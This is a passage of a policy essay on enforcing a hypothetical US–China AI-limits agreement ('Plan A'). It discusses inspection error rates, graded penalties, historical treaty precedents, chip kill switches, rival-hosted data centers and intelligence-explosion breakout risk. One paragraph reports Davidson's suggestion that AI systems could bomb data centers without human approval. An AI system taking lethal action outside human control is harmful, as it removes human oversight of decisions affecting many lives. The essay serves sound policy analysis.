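| One check, then a thorough inspection that catches 95% of cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites | 16 | 97% | 76% |

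The third row matters because two checks often produce the same error. If a company's permitted work looks like training in power meter readings, it may look like training in network tap data too.

Requiring confirmation before responding also lets more cheaters escape. In the earlier invented case, cutting detection from 80% to 64% would turn the American gain of 2 at medium inspection into a loss of 2.8. At 76%, the United States would still be 0.8 ahead, but that is less than China would need as a concession. The parties therefore need to take some action before they are sure.

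The two governments would also interpret the same alarm differently. If Washington believed that cheating was happening at 30% of Chinese sites, it would estimate an 87% chance that a single alarm was real. If Beijing knew that there was no cheating at its sites, it would see the alarm as a false accusation.

Automatic snapback after one alarm would be a serious mistake under these conditions. If China had 50 listed sites, all complying with the limits, one round of checks would still have a 92% chance of flagging at least one. Most of the penalties would punish honest conduct, and a government that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to comply.

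### What each side could take back

The table ranks concessions from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

| Concession | How a government could withdraw it | What the other side would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | The operator cuts off access the same day | Models it has already trained |
| Chip licenses | Officials stop approving shipments | Chips already delivered |
| Delivered chips that need regular permission to run | Whoever holds the codes stops sending them | Trained models, and any chips whose lock it has defeated |
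| Delivered chips without a lock | Only by seizing or destroying them | All the chips |
| Published research | Not possible | All of it |
| Secrets that inspectors have seen | Not possible | Everything the inspectors remember |

Withdrawing benefits would work mainly for the United States, which would be granting the chip licenses. If China suspected the United States of cheating, it could send American inspectors home, but the United States would presumably do the same to Chinese inspectors, and China would then know even less about the program it suspected. China could instead suspend exports of minerals such as gallium. That would hurt American industry without ending the inspections, so negotiators might write it into the agreement as China's equivalent of suspending chip licenses.

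### A graded response

An agreement could start with steps that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong and save severe steps for confirmed violations. The steps and deadlines below are illustrative.

| Step | What triggers it | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | One alarm | The host explains, preserves its records and switches off the flagged chips | 7 days |
| Special inspection | An unconvincing explanation | Inspectors visit the site and compare its records with its chips | 14 days |
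| Suspension | A confirmed violation, or a refused inspection | The other side suspends its latest concession | Until the host corrects the problem |
| Withdrawal | A second confirmed violation, or one too large to be a mistake | All concessions stop and the limit no longer binds either side | None |

Switching off the flagged chips would allow more time for consultation and inspection, which could take up to 21 days. At the speeds used earlier, 100,000 chips could reach a cap of 10²⁶ calculations in 29 days. An honest owner would lose up to three weeks of business on the flagged chips, and the agreement could provide compensation for that loss.

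A refused inspection should not count as proof of cheating, because the host may be protecting an unrelated secret, as Iraq was in the 1990s. But refusal must still carry a penalty. MIRI's draft treaty would let either government block a short-notice inspection on its own territory, and a cheater would always do so if there were no penalty.

Mild penalties deter less. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating, because being caught cut a country's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. If being caught led only to a suspension that left the country with 2.2, the chance would have to be 70%. A check followed by a thorough inspection would be enough, since it catches 76% of cheaters, but two equal checks would catch only 64%.

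The consultation step has a Cold War precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, where their delegations met privately to discuss compliance with that year's arms agreements. In 1973 American officials asked about what looked like forbidden new missile silos. The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and the Americans eventually accepted the explanation. An automatic penalty might have ended the agreement over a mistaken suspicion.

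The commission did much worse with a real violation. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defenses did not allow one. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. A six-year argument was tolerable because the radar was itself years from completion, but it would be far too slow for a training run that takes a month. The commission also had no concession comparable to chip licenses that it could suspend.

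Iran's 2015 nuclear deal had a much harsher mechanism. Any participant could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China called this illegitimate. Iran still had its highly enriched uranium and the knowledge to make more. By late November it had renounced an inspection agreement reached in September.

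A US–China agreement could copy the Iran deal's rule that one party can restore restrictions alone, but not much else. The Iran sanctions put many countries' pressure on one much weaker country, whereas China and the United States can each veto any Security Council action. The Iran deal also began to collapse in 2018, when the United States left even though inspectors had not found that Iran had broken it. Astral Codex Ten says the deal barely lasted two years. China would want protection against an American exit as well as a procedure for handling its own violations.

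### Plan A's destructible chips

A graded response does not recover chips that China already owns, and Plan A would let both countries build far more. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that these extra chips could make the end of the agreement more dangerous than never having had one. Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves them and progress becomes extremely fast.

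Davidson takes his numbers from Plan A's own supplements, in which the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040. A country that broke the agreement could also use any banned methods that researchers had already published.

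Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the data centers the other had built since signing. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and recommends using both.

One way to respond is to put a kill switch in every new chip. Each country's new chips would run only while the other country sent them a code, so either government could withhold its codes and shut down the other's new chips without military force. Kokotajlo accepts, though, that politicians might fear that someone could hack or secretly disable the switch.

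The other way is cruder and harder to fool. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. In a crisis, each country could seize the other's sites near its border, though Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck the chips before they could be captured. He thinks such a seizure would be much less likely to start a war than Chinese missiles hitting data centers in Northern Virginia. He wants the arrangement to give the two countries a way to de-escalate and avoid World War III.

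Both countries would keep the computing power they had before the agreement, so destruction would return them to roughly where they started. It would not undo what they had learned in the meantime, including any improvements to algorithms, which is one reason Plan A favors adding chips instead.

### Would either country accept this?

Washington and Beijing would each give their greatest rival the power to cripple their economy. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that leaders would find this danger concrete and certain, while the danger from AI would still seem vague. They would probably sign only if they were very afraid of AI.

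The host countries would have to agree too. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers, especially if Canada is chosen because the United States could easily attack the data centers there. Thezvi thinks good enough economic terms would solve this. Kokotajlo would choose another country if Canada refused. He thinks several countries would volunteer, because a host could ask for money, part ownership and the ability to see what the data centers were doing.

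Hosts would also gain the power to destroy the chips. Kokotajlo counts this as part of the offer's appeal, but accepts that arguments over who gets to destroy what could make the negotiations fail. Davidson points out that if Europe catches up with the leaders, some European data centers would have to be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then depend on China to destroy the rest of Europe's computing power.

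The agreement would also have to settle how much China stood to lose. According to Davidson, Plan A would give the United States 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Of the older chips that both would keep in storage, safe from destruction, the United States has 80% and China 8%. Destroying everything newer would leave the United States with ten times China's computing power, up from less than twice as much. Beijing could reasonably object to a remedy that would hurt it so much more.

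### Misuse and false alarms

Either government could threaten to use the switch in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. Kokotajlo's safeguard is that a government that destroyed the other side's chips would expect to lose its own, so it should be unwilling to do so over a tariff. For smaller disputes, he would rely on ordinary pressure such as tariffs or extra controls.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this may not be enough. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain from destroying both countries' chips. An unstable American president might destroy them for no good reason. The first danger seems smaller given the ten-to-one split, but the losses would do little to deter a leader who ignored them.

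A threat that would badly hurt the government making it also creates the opposite problem, because that government may be unwilling to carry it out. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Davidson points out that here the same fear would stop the victim from punishing the cheater. If the United States started a forbidden project, China could destroy American data centers only by accepting the loss of its own.

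Suppose that if China acted, it would certainly lose its data centers, a loss of 20 units. Suppose also that a successful American breakout would mean a loss of 100 for China, and that half of real violations would succeed. With the error rates above, China's expected loss from doing nothing is about 12 after one alarm, so it should hold back, and about 42 after two, so it should act. But Kokotajlo expects the loss from destroyed data centers to grow as economies come to depend on AI. If it reached 50, China should hold back even after two alarms, and Washington could work this out too.

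Davidson argues that destroying data centers would not be enough if the cheater still had chip factories and robots that could quickly build more. Plan A therefore lets the rival destroy those as well, so carrying out the threat late in the 2030s would mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies.

Kokotajlo admits that governments might be unwilling to enforce the agreement. In his example, an American company claims to have found a safe way to build superintelligence, other countries are only fairly convinced, and nobody wants to destroy the world economy over a risk that probably won't materialize. The United States then goes ahead. He still prefers this outcome to the present race, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks. That answer works if the safety claim is sound, but if it isn't, superintelligence would arrive much faster than it would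 have without the agreement.

Speed makes false alarms more dangerous. A nuclear power can see missiles on radar, but the critique notes that the warning of an AI breakout might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Confirming the warning would take time, and Davidson thinks a delay of even a few days could be fatal if an intelligence explosion takes only a week or two. The cheater could also copy its models elsewhere before it lost its data centers.

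His possible fix is to let very reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval once they detect a violation. If these systems checked 50 honest sites every month for ten years, they would make 6,000 checks. To keep the chance of a mistaken attack below 1% over that time, they could wrongly flag a site at most about once in 600,000 checks, compared with once in 20 for the hypothetical inspectors at the start of this section.

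The switches would probably make a slow, obvious breakdown safer. For instance, if both governments publicly abandoned the agreement, they could disable the new chips before either had gained much from them. But the switches could well make a fast, ambiguous crisis worse, because each side would feel pressure to act before it knew what had happened.

Davidson would avoid most of the problem by starting with the alternative mentioned earlier, which restricts new chips and lets algorithms improve. If the agreement then collapsed, the two countries would need time to build more computing power. They could also switch to adding chips later, whereas a country that had already built huge data centers would be very reluctant to destroy them. Kokotajlo considers this alternative reasonable but worries that new kinds of algorithms could break existing safety methods. He also thinks that safer designs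 may need much more computing power, which would be easier to spare if the two countries kept building data centers. In a smaller package, the chip swap in the sample schedule would work similarly to Davidson's proposal, because it would add no computing power that anyone would later have to disable.

### Deciding what is allowed

Plan A explains in detail how each country would monitor the other and how it could destroy the other's data centers. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost nothing between monitoring and destruction, and that it doesn't say how the two governments would decide which AI work to permit.

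The critique uses an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, while American regulators want to ban it because safety tests before release would no longer mean much. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

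According to the critique, an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules. The author cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system and asks whether the plan is to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The author also suspects the gap would be hard to fill, because with only two members there is nobody to break a tie, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

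One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had made the right choice. The author argued that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute, and said the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The critic answered that governments would be less willing to sign without a procedure, a point the reply had not addressed.

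The critic's argument is stronger, although the trade example shows the limits of written rules. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. A powerful country can disable a procedure it dislikes, but it has to do so openly, so other governments can see which rule it has abandoned.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown more seriously if enough of them appeared. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor such an agreement, because AI developers have already passed many points that people once considered obvious red lines.

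The need for such decisions depends partly on the type of limit. Under Plan A's ceiling on capability, the two governments would have to judge every important new method. Under a cap on training calculations, they would argue mostly about facts, such as how many chips a site had used and for how long. But they would still have to revise the cap as better methods let developers do more with the same number of calculations. They could agree at the start that the cap would fall by a fixed percentage every year unless both approved a change. Either country could then prevent the limit from loosening without threatening the other's data centers.
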